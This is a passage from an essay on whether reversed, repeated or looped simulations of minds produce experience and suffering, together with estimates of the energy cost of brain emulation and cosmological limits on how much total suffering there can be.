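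Corbin could reply that the clock is not part of the mind. Each state of the mind contains the same memories whichever way the computer runs. Suppose a simulated woman burns her hand at noon and remembers it at one o'clock. When the computer runs backwards, it reaches the one o'clock state first, and in that state she remembers the burn. When it reaches noon, she has no memory of the hour between noon and one. Each state on its own therefore gives her the usual impression that time is moving from noon towards one.

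If experience depends only on the state of a mind at each moment, the reversed run has all the same experiences, and none of them feels backwards. Reducing Suffering's *which computations do i care about* uses a related test of whether someone could tell two of their own brains apart "from the inside". The woman could not tell the two runs apart this way. But most functionalists think each state also has to cause the next in the right way, so they deny that a film of a brain has experiences.

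### What depends on what in a reversed run

A two-bit example shows how the dependencies change. One bit represents a light and the other represents a memory of it. The machine flips the memory bit if the light is on, and running the operation in reverse clears the memory.

| Direction | Before the step | After the step | Result if someone turns the light off just before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
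| Forwards | Light 1, memory 0 | Light 1, memory 1 | The memory stays at 0 and matches the light |
| Backwards | Light 1, memory 1 | Light 1, memory 0 | The memory stays at 1 and does not match the light |

The memory is a memory of the light because, in the forward run, the light determines its content. In the reversed run, the memory already exists before the step, and the light determines only whether the step clears it.

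A reversed run is still more than a film, because a disturbance changes what comes next according to fixed rules, but they are the rules of a different program. Kanai and Ma require a copy to respond to disturbances as the original does, and a reversed run would not. The present state of mind would also no longer determine the next one, as in the example of the forgotten telephone number.

A functionalist could still side with Corbin by treating organisation as a pattern without a direction. In a reversible machine, neighbouring states determine each other, so the pattern is the same both ways. The question is then whether the direction of cause and effect matters to a mind. Functionalists usually define a mental state partly by its causes and effects. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain makes people pull away. In a reversed run, the pulling away comes first and leads to the pain. This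 is a good reason to doubt that the mind feels pain in a reversed run, but it isn't conclusive.

It also leaves open whether a reversed run has some unfamiliar experience of its own. The mind could never report such an experience, because every word it produced would be a word from the forward run, played in reverse.

### "Untorture"

Aaronson coined the word "untorture" for running a tortured simulation backwards until no trace of the torture remains. He suggested that only irreversible systems allow moral acts with irreversible consequences.

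Aaronson applied the same reasoning to Schrödinger's cat, which is in a superposition of alive and dead inside a sealed box. To show that the cat is in a superposition, an experimenter would need control precise enough to also turn the dead cat back into a live one. He concluded that the experiment involves no cruelty, because killing normally means doing something nobody can undo.

The idea that running a mind backwards undoes harm is more convincing for death than for pain. Death is bad largely because it is permanent, so reversing it removes most of the harm, but pain is bad while it is happening. Aaronson had earlier opposed any irreversible destruction of thoughts or knowledge, except perhaps by their owner. Reversing a run may be acceptable by that standard, since the computer can recover the thoughts by running forwards again. But the standard concerns what people lose, and torture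 also harms people by causing them pain.

A perfect reversal removes the victim's memories, injuries and trauma, so the torture has no lasting consequences for the victim, but it does not follow that the torture never happened. If a patient were in agony throughout an operation and then took a drug that removed every memory and after-effect of it, most people would say that the patient had suffered.

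Aaronson went further. When members of his audience asked whether destroying every physical record of an atrocity such as the Holocaust would cause it never to have happened, he accepted that it would. He stressed that this would require running history backwards, because burning books and silencing witnesses would still leave traces in the air, the soil and the light leaving the Earth.

Daniel Freeman agreed with Aaronson that running a reversible simulation of torture would be no worse than writing down its starting conditions. But he also saw no difference between his own conversation and a simulated one, and these two opinions are hard to reconcile. If a simulated conversation feels like a real one, simulated torture should feel like real torture, while writing down its starting conditions hurts nobody.

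In an online discussion of the talk, *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a contributor gives a good argument that later reversal cannot make past pain unreal. A computer simulates Alice and a room that absorbs her waste heat. A quantum coin toss later determines whether the heat escapes into space for good or the computer runs Alice and her room back to the start. The events before the toss are the same either way, so Alice cannot have been conscious in one case and not in the other. Anyone who rejects this has to accept that a later event can determine whether someone is in pain now. Aaronson accepted that in his reply about the mirror.

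Other contributors disagreed about whether an operator could reverse the simulation of a person and still keep a mathematical proof that the person had written. Bennett's method allows this on an ordinary reversible computer by copying the proof before the reversal. The copy is a surviving record, however, so a mind that does useful work always leaves at least its answer behind.

### Reversing an artificial observer

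Physicists have proposed experiments that would reverse an observer. In 1985 David Deutsch imagined an artificial intelligence that looks at a qubit, the quantum version of a bit, in a superposition of 0 and 1. The AI writes a note saying that it knows exactly one of the two values, without revealing which. The experimenters then reverse the observation but keep the note, and a further measurement shows that both values were present. Deutsch argued that the AI would have to conclude that more than one copy of itself had existed and that the copies had merged into its present self.

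Wiseman and colleagues argue that the note could not be evidence that a reversed thought occurred. An observer thinking about 0 would write a slightly different note from one thinking about 1, perhaps with an extra comma, and that difference would ruin the reversal. To avoid this, the observer would have to fix the exact wording beforehand and write it regardless of what it saw, so the note would not show what the observer had thought.

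In the experiment that Wiseman and colleagues propose, the observer is QUALL-E, a text-based AI of human-level intelligence that runs on a quantum computer. Each trial has three stages:

1. QUALL-E and a distant person called Bob each receive one of two entangled qubits, whose measured values are linked.
2. QUALL-E observes its qubit, thinks about the result and sends a message to Alice, all within about a second.
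3. Alice either reads the message or sends it back unread and makes the computer run in reverse for another second. If she reverses it, she then measures the qubit herself.

Quantum theory predicts that, over many trials, Alice's and Bob's results will show a pattern that conflicts with four assumptions taken together: a choice can affect only events in its future, thoughts depend on physical processes, one's own communicable thoughts are absolutely real, and the thoughts of an equally intelligent being are just as real. If the prediction is right, at least one assumption is false. One could deny that thoughts are absolutely real and say that QUALL-E saw 0 or 1 only relative to something else. But one could reject a different assumption instead, so the experiment would not show that reversed thoughts never happened.

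Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, points out a gap in the proof. There might be one QUALL-E before the observation, two with different thoughts after it, and one again after the reversal. Kent thinks this could be true even if there is only one world. The last second before the reversal would then contain two seconds of thought, one for each QUALL-E.

Wiseman and colleagues would require QUALL-E's consent and an ethics committee's approval for the reversal, and might have to let QUALL-E withdraw during any trial. QUALL-E might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that the reversal would be unpleasant. It might also believe that the reversal would destroy the QUALL-E that made the observation and create a new one.

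The experiment is a long way off. By one estimate, a second of QUALL-E's thought would take almost 600 years at error-correction speeds considered realistic for early machines. The proposed design keeps an extra bit for every logic operation, which raises the memory from 10¹⁵ bits to about 10¹⁹. It does this instead of using Bennett's memory-saving method in order to save time.

Laux and Cavalcanti (2026), in *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers*, ran a much simpler version on an IBM machine. Their observers are small reversible circuits, one of which uses its first observation to predict the result of a second, while another uses its first observation to set the size of a bet. All of them produced results that conflict with the assumptions if such circuits count as observers. Laux and Cavalcanti do not claim that the circuits are equivalent to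 people. Their experiment shows that engineers can reverse an observation that a machine has stored and acted on, but not what a reversal would be like for a mind.

### How often does each moment run?

Bennett's memory-saving strategy takes an average of about 58 moves per step for a 1,024-step computation. In the simplest version, each move runs one step, either forwards to save a checkpoint or backwards to remove one, and about 29 of the 58 moves go each way. If each step is a second of a mind's life, the mind ends up with 17 minutes of memories, but the computer has run more than 16 hours of those seconds, counting every repeat in both directions.

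How much experience this adds depends on which runs count:

| Schedule for 1,024 steps | Checkpoints | If every run counts | If only forward runs count | If exact repeats add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save every step | 1,024 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 parts at each of two levels | 63 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Fewest moves with 11 checkpoints | 11 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| Bennett's strategy | 11 | 58 | 29 | 1 |

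The last three columns give the average amount of experience per step, compared with a single ordinary run. If the machine also has to run backwards within each move to clear its working memory, it makes about 58 runs in each direction.

Bennett's strategy repeats some steps far more often than others. At every level, the machine runs the first half of a stretch twice, once to compute it and once to undo it, and the second half only once. Over ten levels, the first of the 1,024 steps runs 1,024 times and the last runs once. A painful second at the beginning could therefore add far more suffering than the same second at the end.

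Bennett's Brownian computer also repeats steps, but it rarely goes back far. When driven at 0.01 kT per step, it has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of ever retracing its previous 1,000 steps. Wiseman and colleagues estimate that a second of human-level thought takes about 10¹¹ sequential steps, so the machine would almost never repeat a whole thought.

### Does an exact repeat add experience?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and argues for Duplication.

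Bostrom's simplest argument against Unification is that, if it were true, making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would cause no additional pain. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state already existed elsewhere. He finds this implausible, especially since the universe may be infinite. In an infinite universe, every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. If so, Unification would mean that nobody could cause or prevent any experience.

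A critic who signed as Bruno called this "wishful thinking" in an online discussion. The complaint is fair, because a conclusion can be morally disastrous and still be true. Bruno thought ethics could survive even if this one were true, because some experiences are more common than others. If so, repeating a painful run might still matter by making that pain more common.

Bostrom has another argument against Unification that does not depend on ethics. Astronomers measure the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang as 2.7 K. In an infinite universe, some observers get 3.1 K by mistake. The measurement is good evidence because far more observers get the right answer than the wrong one. Under Unification, identical experiences count only once, so the wrong answer would be about as common as the right one and the evidence would be worthless.

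The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification Bostrom could find. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving the same sensations. A surgeon swaps small parts between them until each brain consists entirely of the other's matter. If you were one of the brains, no single swap would move you, yet you would end up at the other end of the table. Zuboff inferred that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there are two working brains throughout, each of which can have its own experience.

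Bostrom imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise to find out when one mind becomes two. Drawing an imaginary line down each wire changes nothing, but inserting insulation along that line creates two computers, because each half could then respond independently to a different input.

Bostrom discusses computers that run at the same time, but his test suggests that Bennett's repeated forward runs are separate too. The machine starts each run from saved information, so a disturbance during one need not affect another. The test also helps with Aaronson's puzzle about a computer that runs a brain simulation three times to catch errors. Three complete runs followed by a vote would produce three minds. If the computer triples each logic gate and combines the results immediately, it produces only one, because a single gate does too little to have an experience.

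For the same reason, the size of Bennett's steps matters. Repeating a step that lasts a second repeats a substantial piece of experience, but a step that lasts a billionth of a second contains almost none. Bennett's strategy never runs more than two steps forwards before going back to clear one, so with steps that short, a repeated thought would consist of many tiny pieces with interruptions between them. Bostrom's argument does not settle whether those pieces add up to another experience.

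The quantity of experience need not be a whole number. Bostrom imagines a computer whose gates follow their rules only most of the time, but which happens to run a mind's program perfectly. As the gates become less reliable, there is no obvious point at which the experience disappears. He suggests that its quantity falls gradually, so that a machine might produce 0.85 of a mind, although the experience would feel no different. A reversed run, which keeps some of a mind's dependencies and loses others, might similarly produce a quantity of experience between zero and one.

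### Going round a closed loop

In a closed simulated world that returns to its starting state, each cycle repeats the last one exactly. The inhabitants cannot tell which cycle they are in, because a memory of an earlier cycle would make the current one different from it.

Bostrom's insulation test is less helpful here. Each lap begins with the state the previous lap produced, so a disturbance in one would carry over into the next. This dependence doesn't show that the laps share one experience, since in ordinary life today also depends on yesterday, and nobody concludes that the two days share one experience. The laps also differ in what happens around the computer, since the operators could watch one on Monday and another on Tuesday.

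His argument about pain applies more directly. Under Unification, an operator who had already run a lap containing an hour of torture could run it a billion more times without adding any suffering, whereas under Duplication each lap would add another hour. This conclusion does not depend on whether reversed runs count, because the computer runs forwards for the whole lap. If the operator instead ran the world forwards to a certain point and then backwards to the start, each round trip would, under Duplication, add at least the hour from its forward half.

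## The energy cost of a year of experience

A single run of a year in a mind's life has an energy cost that one can estimate. A year has 31.6 million seconds, so an emulation that needs 10¹⁵ operations for each second of its life performs about 3.2 × 10²² of them in a subjective year. Here an operation is a floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in a form like scientific notation. The table takes this emulation as its reference case and assumes that the computer performs each operation once:

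| Mind | Assumptions | Power at human speed | Energy per subjective year | Relative to a brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | Constant 20 W | 20 W | 175 kWh | 1 |
| Emulation on current chips | 10¹⁵ operations a second at 6.25 × 10⁻¹³ J each | 625 W | 5,500 kWh | 31 |
| Emulation at the Landauer limit | 10¹⁵ operations a second, each erasing 1,000 bits at 300 K | 2.9 mW | 25 Wh | 1/7,000 |
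| Emulation on reversible hardware | 10¹⁵ operations a second, each losing a thousandth of the energy in the row above | 2.9 µW | 0.025 Wh | 1/7,000,000 |

The figure for current chips comes from NVIDIA, which advertises 1.6 × 10²⁰ sixteen-bit operations a second for a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors. Real programs seldom reach this peak. With eight-bit numbers, the same data centre performs over four times as many operations a second, which would reduce the energy for a subjective year to about 1,250 kWh. Scientific computing usually needs 64 bits. The most efficient machine in TOP500's *Green500 June 2026* (2026), a ranking of supercomputers by measured efficiency, performs 73 billion 64-bit operations per joule. At that rate, a subjective year would take 120,000 kWh.

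According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI hardware has been getting roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. If that continued, in about ten years an emulation on ordinary chips would use no more energy than a brain, and in about 37 years it would reach the figure in the Landauer row. The trend will probably stop well before then, because ordinary switching wastes the many kT of energy that protect a bit from noise.

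The assumption of 1,000 erased bits per operation is rough. To multiply two sixteen-bit floating-point numbers, a chip has to multiply two 11-digit binary numbers, which takes 121 AND gates and about a hundred small adders of several gates each. If most of these gates erase about a bit, the total is around 1,000. But the multiplication turns 32 bits into 16, so a machine that uncomputed the intermediate results would need to erase only 16 bits, and the year would take 0.4 Wh. The 25 Wh in the table is therefore a limit only for machines that erase at every gate.

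Nobody has built the hardware that the last row assumes. It would dissipate a hundredth as much energy per bit as the most optimistic figure for the spin gates that Loss proposed. The row also leaves out the extra moves that Bennett's methods require, which at least double the energy. Erasing a billion bits of raw sensory data every second would add only a millionth to the total.

### How much computing does a brain do?

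The reference figure of 10¹⁵ operations a second comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith gave most weight to estimates that model the brain's mechanisms. For example, if 10¹⁴ synapses each receive one signal a second, and a computer needs ten operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, it must perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. He found it plausible that estimates of this kind could range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

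Another method starts from a piece of the brain that artificial systems can already imitate, such as part of the visual system, and scales up to the whole. Carlsmith trusted this less, because the artificial system may not do everything the tissue does. He also used Landauer's principle to set an upper bound. The brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, so if reproducing its work takes no more than one operation per erased bit, 7 × 10²¹ operations a second would be enough. He only briefly discussed a fourth method, based on how much information neurons send each other.

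Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. He warned that the science is far from settled and that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

Later estimates have stayed close to Carlsmith's. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ and treats its counts of "brain-equivalents" as accurate to within a factor of ten. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ to forecast the number of AI systems with mind-like traits, so this agreement adds little evidence.

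A more serious difficulty is that Carlsmith asked what it takes to perform tasks as well as a brain. A program might do that with a quite different internal organisation, and on the functionalist view it might then have different experiences or none. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, reserves the word "emulation" for a model that also reproduces the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Nobody knows what level of detail is enough. The model may have to include hormones, the non-neuronal cells called glia, or the states of individual molecules. The report describes the hardware requirements as radically uncertain and cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

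The energy in the table grows in proportion to the number of operations:

| Operations per subjective second | Current chips | Landauer limit | Reversible hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 55 kWh | 0.25 Wh | 0.00025 Wh |
| 10¹⁵ | 5,500 kWh | 25 Wh | 0.025 Wh |
| 10¹⁷ | 550,000 kWh | 2.5 kWh | 2.5 Wh |
| 10²¹ | 5.5 billion kWh | 25,000 kWh | 25 kWh |
| 10³⁰ | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ kWh | 2.5 × 10¹³ kWh | 25 billion kWh |

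Across Carlsmith's plausible range of computing requirements, an emulation on current chips uses between a third of a brain's energy and about 3,000 times the brain's energy. At the Landauer limit, it would use less than the brain's 175 kWh a year if it needed fewer than about 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.

Beyond that point, a machine that erases 1,000 bits per operation uses more energy than the brain it copies. The brain cannot be erasing that many bits, so the excess comes from the method of simulation. An emulation that followed individual molecules would be simulating reversible physics, and Michael Frank pointed out that a reversible computer can do this with little overhead. Reversible hardware would therefore save the most energy on the most detailed emulations, which seem to need impractical amounts of energy on ordinary machines.

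### Moving the data

The figures so far cover arithmetic, but a computer also has to store the mind and fetch data as needed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a human brain has 170 trillion synapses, each of which takes about 100 bits to describe. That comes to roughly two petabytes, or two million gigabytes.

NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre could do the arithmetic for 160,000 reference emulations at human speed, but its fast memory, at most 42 petabytes, would hold only about 20. These emulations could use the idle processors by running much faster than people, if the data arrived in time. The processors' own memory can deliver 800 petabytes a second. If the program had to read every synapse's data once per subjective second, the whole site could produce at most 400 subjective seconds each second. A subjective year would then take 2.2 million kWh,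 400 times the figure in the first table.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the connections between processors now limit simulations of mammalian brains more than raw processing power does. Carlsmith mentions a simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synapses. The computer didn't have that much memory, so it regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Brains store memories where they use them, which avoids much of the work of moving data between memory and processors, but *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* still puts communication at about 95% of the energy that neurons use.

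### Why slow computing isn't free

With ideal reversible hardware, 0.025 Wh a year looks almost free, and running more slowly would reduce it further. That is misleading, because a slow machine is busy for longer. Suppose that a machine at full speed needs hardware costing h and energy costing e for each subjective year. Slowing it by a factor s divides the energy per operation by s, as in an adiabatic circuit. But each subjective year now occupies the hardware for s times as long, so the total cost is

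hs + e/s.

The product of the two terms is eh at any speed. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so the best slowdown is s = √(e/h). Hardware and energy then each cost √(eh), for a total of 2√(eh).

As an example, take an adiabatic computer that uses 5,500 kWh per subjective year at full speed, the same as current chips. At 10 cents per kWh, e is $550. Let the hardware be very cheap, with a rent of $5.50 a year:

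| Slowdown | Hardware | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $550 | $555.50 |
| 3 | $16.50 | $183 | $200 |
| 10 | $55 | $55 | $110 |
| 30 | $165 | $18 | $183 |
| 100 | $550 | $5.50 | $555.50 |
| 1,000 | $5,500 | $0.55 | $5,500.55 |

At the best speed, the emulation still uses 550 kWh a year, about three times as much as a brain. Running it at a thousandth of full speed would reduce the electricity bill to 55 cents, but the total cost would be ten times as high as at full speed.

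Slow reversible computing saves money only when processors cost little compared with the energy they use, as they do in this example. If the rent were $2,200 a year, the best s would be a half, so the owner should run the machine at twice the reference speed if it could go that fast.

This trade-off explains why Hanson expects ems to spend equally on hardware and energy. In the formula, spending on the two is equal at the best speed, whatever their prices. Hanson expects the same balance in factories that use reversible manufacturing. It would not hold for ordinary chips, whose switching energy hardly depends on speed.

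Hanson also expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times faster. This is consistent with the formula, in which faster computing costs more per subjective year, because a mind can speed up without its processors running faster. An owner who wants a mind to think twice as fast can spread its work over twice as many processors, each still running at its best speed. The energy and processor time per subjective year then stay the same, as long as the work divides up easily enough.

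Because of the square root, making energy a hundred times cheaper lowers the total only tenfold, and so does making hardware a hundred times cheaper. Thornton notes that adiabatic circuits usually carry each signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. If that doubled h, the total would rise by 41%. But Quanta Magazine points out that slower chips may need less cooling, so engineers could pack them more tightly and save materials. Repeated moves raise the total more than extra devices do, because they increase both h and e. A schedule that takes 27 moves per step makes h, e and the total all 27 times larger.

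A civilisation that cared only about energy would face the same trade-off, since processors wear out and making new ones takes energy. If the hardware for one mind took 550 kWh to make and lasted ten years, h would be 55 kWh a year. With e at 5,500 kWh, the best slowdown would again be ten, and the total would be 1,100 kWh per subjective year, half for running the machine and half for replacing it. If the hardware lasted a thousand years instead, the total would fall to 110 kWh, at a slowdown of 100, so durability may matter as much as efficiency.

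### Memory costs the same at any speed

A mind's memory occupies the same space whether the mind thinks quickly or slowly. If storing it costs m per calendar year, a mind that runs s times slower pays ms for each subjective year, and the total becomes

(h + m)s + e/s.

Suppose memory in the earlier example costs $49.50 a year. The best slowdown drops from 10 to about 3.2, and the total cost rises from $110 to $348. The owner can reduce this cost by keeping the mind at its original speed and sharing the work among ten times as many processors, each running ten times slower. Hardware and energy then cost $110 as before, and the mind needs only one year of storage per subjective year, for a total of $159.50. When memory is expensive, it is therefore cheaper to run a fast mind on many slow processors than to slow the mind down. This approach is limited by how much of the mind's work can be done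 in parallel.

*Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains how Hanson used a similar argument to find the slowest speed worth choosing for an emulation on ordinary processors. An emulation running at half speed needs about half as much computing power but the same memory, so slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main cost, then saves very little. From estimates of the brain's computation and storage, Hanson put this slowest speed between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle speed, a mind that had been running since the Big Bang would have experienced a little over a year.

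These speeds make sense only if computing at human speed costs vastly more than memory. One Rubin processor can do the arithmetic for four minds like the reference emulation, but it would take the memory of about 7,000 to hold one mind's two petabytes. On hardware like this, memory would already be the main cost at human speed, so slowing down would save almost nothing. Cheaper, slower storage could make slowing down worthwhile for minds that run very slowly. Hanson expects retired emulations to live cheaply by running slowly, which seems right only if storage is much cheaper than the processors or if a mind needs far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second.

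Maintaining memory also takes energy. Suppose that noise flips each of the 1.7 × 10¹⁶ bits once a year on average and that correcting a flip erases one bit. At 300 K, this takes at least 0.00005 J per calendar year, far less than the 91 J (0.025 Wh) that the reversible emulation uses for its operations. But slowing the machine reduces the energy used for operations and increases the upkeep per subjective year. The two are equal at a slowdown of about 1,400, where they total 0.13 J. Slowing the mind further would increase the energy it uses per subjective year.

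## Does finite energy still limit the total amount of suffering?

If every year of experience uses energy, there is a simple argument that the total amount of suffering must have an upper limit:

1. A civilisation can obtain only a finite amount of usable energy.
2. Every unit of experience uses at least some fixed amount of energy.
3. The total amount of experience is therefore finite, and so is the total amount of suffering.

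The conclusion follows if both premises are true. For example, converting a kilogram of matter entirely into energy yields 2.5 × 10¹³ Wh. If a subjective year always took at least 25 Wh, the figure for an emulation at the Landauer limit, that energy could support at most a trillion subjective years.

Reversible computing undermines the second premise. With a thousandfold saving, the same kilogram could support a quadrillion years, and better hardware could support more. The argument works only if each year requires a minimum amount of energy that no improvement can lower. If each year only had to use some energy, the supply might never run out. For example, the first year could use half of it, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on.

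Landauer's principle sets a firm minimum energy only for erasing information. A mind that forms memories at two bits a second fills about 63 million bits of blank memory in a subjective year. Erasing that many bits for reuse at room temperature takes at least 1.8 × 10⁻¹³ J, so one joule could be enough for 5.5 trillion subjective years of new memories. The second premise is true of this mind, but the limit it implies is extremely high. The premise would also hold if consciousness needs irreversible physical change, though at an unknown rate. In a closed simulated world that erases nothing, any limit has to come from the energy that the reversible steps dissipate.

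### A joint limit on energy, matter and time

Earley's proof gives a minimum cost for reversible steps that depends on speed. In Earley's formula, the number of operations a machine performs per second is at most proportional to the square root of its mass multiplied by the entropy it creates per second. Suppose that a machine of mass M runs steadily for a time t and creates a total entropy S. It creates S/t per second, so it can perform at most c√(MS/t) operations per second, where c depends on the hardware. Multiplying by t gives the total number of operations:

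N ≤ c√(SMt).

Earley's formula describes rates, and this limit on the total is an inference from it. Varying the speed doesn't avoid the limit, because fast periods generate more extra entropy than slow periods save.

An irreversible computer that creates a fixed amount of entropy per operation behaves differently:

| Change | Limit for an irreversible computer | Limit for a reversible computer |
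|---|---|---|
| 100 times the entropy budget | 100 times as high | 10 times as high |
| 100 times the mass | Unchanged | 10 times as high |
| 100 times the duration | Unchanged | 10 times as high |
| All three | 100 times as high | 1,000 times as high |

For a reversible computer, a finite energy supply limits the total amount of experience only when matter and time are also finite. If a civilisation has a fixed amount of matter but no deadline, the formula gives no upper limit.

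The formula also assumes that the only entropy is the entropy of computing. In practice, hardware picks up errors whether or not it is doing anything useful. Suppose that correcting these errors creates entropy v per kilogram per year. Keeping the machine going then uses vMt of the budget and leaves S − vMt for computing. The number of operations is highest when upkeep and computing each take half, which gives

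N ≤ cS/(2√v).

The limit no longer depends on mass or time and is again proportional to the entropy budget. For any given type of hardware, each operation therefore requires a fixed minimum amount of energy, and finite energy limits the total. But this minimum depends on engineering, whereas kT ln 2 is the same for every machine at a given temperature. Reducing upkeep a hundredfold would allow ten times as many operations. This result is also an inference, and it assumes that upkeep grows in proportion to mass.

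### Endless thought on finite energy

The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman defend the first premise in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, in about 150 billion years it will have stretched the light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies more than 5,000-fold. Civilisations will eventually lose contact with everything beyond their own supercluster and have to live on the energy inside it.

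Krauss and Starkman argue that the energy supply would also be finite if the expansion were not accelerating. More and more matter might then come into view, but a civilisation would have to collect it. Beyond a certain distance, the expansion of space overcomes any collector's gravity, and radiation thins out too quickly to make up for the matter out of reach. They found a finite total even though they ignored the energy needed to run the collectors. They say a civilisation might escape the limit by creating new universes, but they consider this much more speculative.

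Finite energy does not necessarily limit the total amount of thought. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for life to continue for ever on a finite supply of energy, which Krauss and Starkman summarise and then criticise. Dyson assumed that a copy of a creature at a lower temperature would have the same experiences, only more slowly. He estimated that each moment of human experience creates about 10²³ bits of entropy at any temperature, but the heat released is proportional to the temperature. A creature at a tenth of the temperature would therefore think at a tenth of the speed and use a hundredth of the power, so each thought would take a tenth of the energy.

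Cooling alone doesn't work for ever, because the creature has to get rid of its heat. The power it uses falls as the square of its temperature, but the most heat it can radiate falls as the cube, so below a certain temperature it would overheat. Dyson's solution was for the creature to hibernate, reducing the fraction of time it spends awake in proportion to its temperature and continuing to radiate heat while it sleeps.

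The following table assumes that the creature's temperature falls in proportion to t⁻⁰·⁴, where t is the age of the universe. One unit of thought or energy is what the creature would get through in 14 billion years at its starting rate:

| Age of the universe, relative to today | Total thought | Total energy used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10⁵ | 45 | 4.5 |
| 10¹⁰ | 495 | 4.95 |
| 10¹⁵ | 4,995 | 4.995 |
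| No end | No limit | 5 |

A person who started at 200 watts would use about 4.4 × 10²⁰ J over an infinite future, which is roughly what the Sun radiates in a microsecond.

Dyson's scheme does not rely on reversible computing. Every moment of thought creates as much entropy as the last, so thinking forever creates an infinite amount of entropy. The total energy used stays finite only because creating the same amount of entropy takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the surroundings have to keep getting colder.

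Accelerating expansion would prevent this. If the acceleration comes from a cosmological constant, a fixed energy in empty space, every observer is surrounded by a horizon that emits faint radiation at a constant temperature. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put this temperature at 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ K. At that temperature, one of Dyson's moments takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻³⁰ J, so a joule could support at most about 10²² years of experience.

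Krauss and Starkman have other objections that don't depend on acceleration. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it. The creature also receives only a finite number of photons from the background radiation over all future time, so it eventually loses thermal contact with its surroundings. And once its thermal energy falls below the gaps between its energy levels, it can hardly radiate.

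*The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that hibernation fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, as Dyson acknowledged. He answered Krauss and Starkman by proposing analog life, which would store information in continuous quantities instead of digits.

Recent observations make the temperature floor less certain. DESI, an instrument in Arizona that maps galaxies, has produced evidence that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, may be changing. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) puts the strength of this evidence at 3.1σ when DESI's data are combined with measurements of the background radiation. Chance would produce a discrepancy that large about once in 500 times. But *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) notes that the result depends on which supernova data are used, and that systematic errors remain possible.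 *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) adds that the data concern the history of the expansion and cannot by themselves identify its cause.

If dark energy fades in the right way, the floor could disappear. Freese and Kinney's *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* presents models of this kind that are consistent with life continuing indefinitely. Alarm clocks and hardware failure would still be problems.

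### Could a reversible mind go on for ever?

Krauss and Starkman also consider reversible computing, which they call the only remaining hope for eternal life. They accept that a computer might perform infinitely many reversible operations with finite energy. But a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite and it cannot keep storing new information without erasing old information. If it erases nothing, it can only repeat the same states, which they describe as an "eternal reshuffling of the same data".

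They do not think it sensible to call this life. That may be a fair judgement about what makes an existence worthwhile, but it doesn't settle how much suffering there can be. If exact repeats add experience, as Bostrom argues, an endless loop that included any suffering would contain an unlimited amount of it, even if nothing new ever happened.

The need for repairs is a better reason to think that such a loop would end. Sandberg and colleagues note that over about 10⁶⁵ years even solid matter flows like a liquid, as its atoms slip past each other by quantum tunnelling. A loop that lasted longer would need repairs, and each repair would use up negentropy. If the supply of negentropy is finite and the rate of damage never falls to zero, the number of laps is finite, though it could be enormous.

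In the later paper *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman argue that the observed acceleration of the universe's expansion limits how much information any civilisation can store and process in the future. The first premise therefore looks fairly secure if the acceleration continues, but more doubtful if it does not.

### Is it worth waiting for a colder universe?

If a joule can power more erasures at lower temperatures, a civilisation might do better to save its energy until the universe cools. Sandberg and colleagues proposed this as a reason why we see no aliens. Older civilisations may have gathered their resources and be aestivating, or lying dormant through a period that is too warm. The background radiation is now at about 3 K. In some 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled below the temperature of the cosmological horizon, and each joule will then power 10³⁰ times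 as many erasures as it does today. The mass of the Earth could then power more erasures than the whole observable universe could now.

Sandberg and colleagues know that reversible computing avoids most erasures. They argue that a civilisation would still need some, to correct errors and to create blank memory. They work out how many erasures a civilisation could afford by converting the ordinary matter of a supercluster into energy. A faster civilisation gives off more heat and therefore has to run warmer. The last two columns translate their totals into years of experience, first for an emulation that erases a thousand bits per operation and then for a mind that erases only two bits a second:

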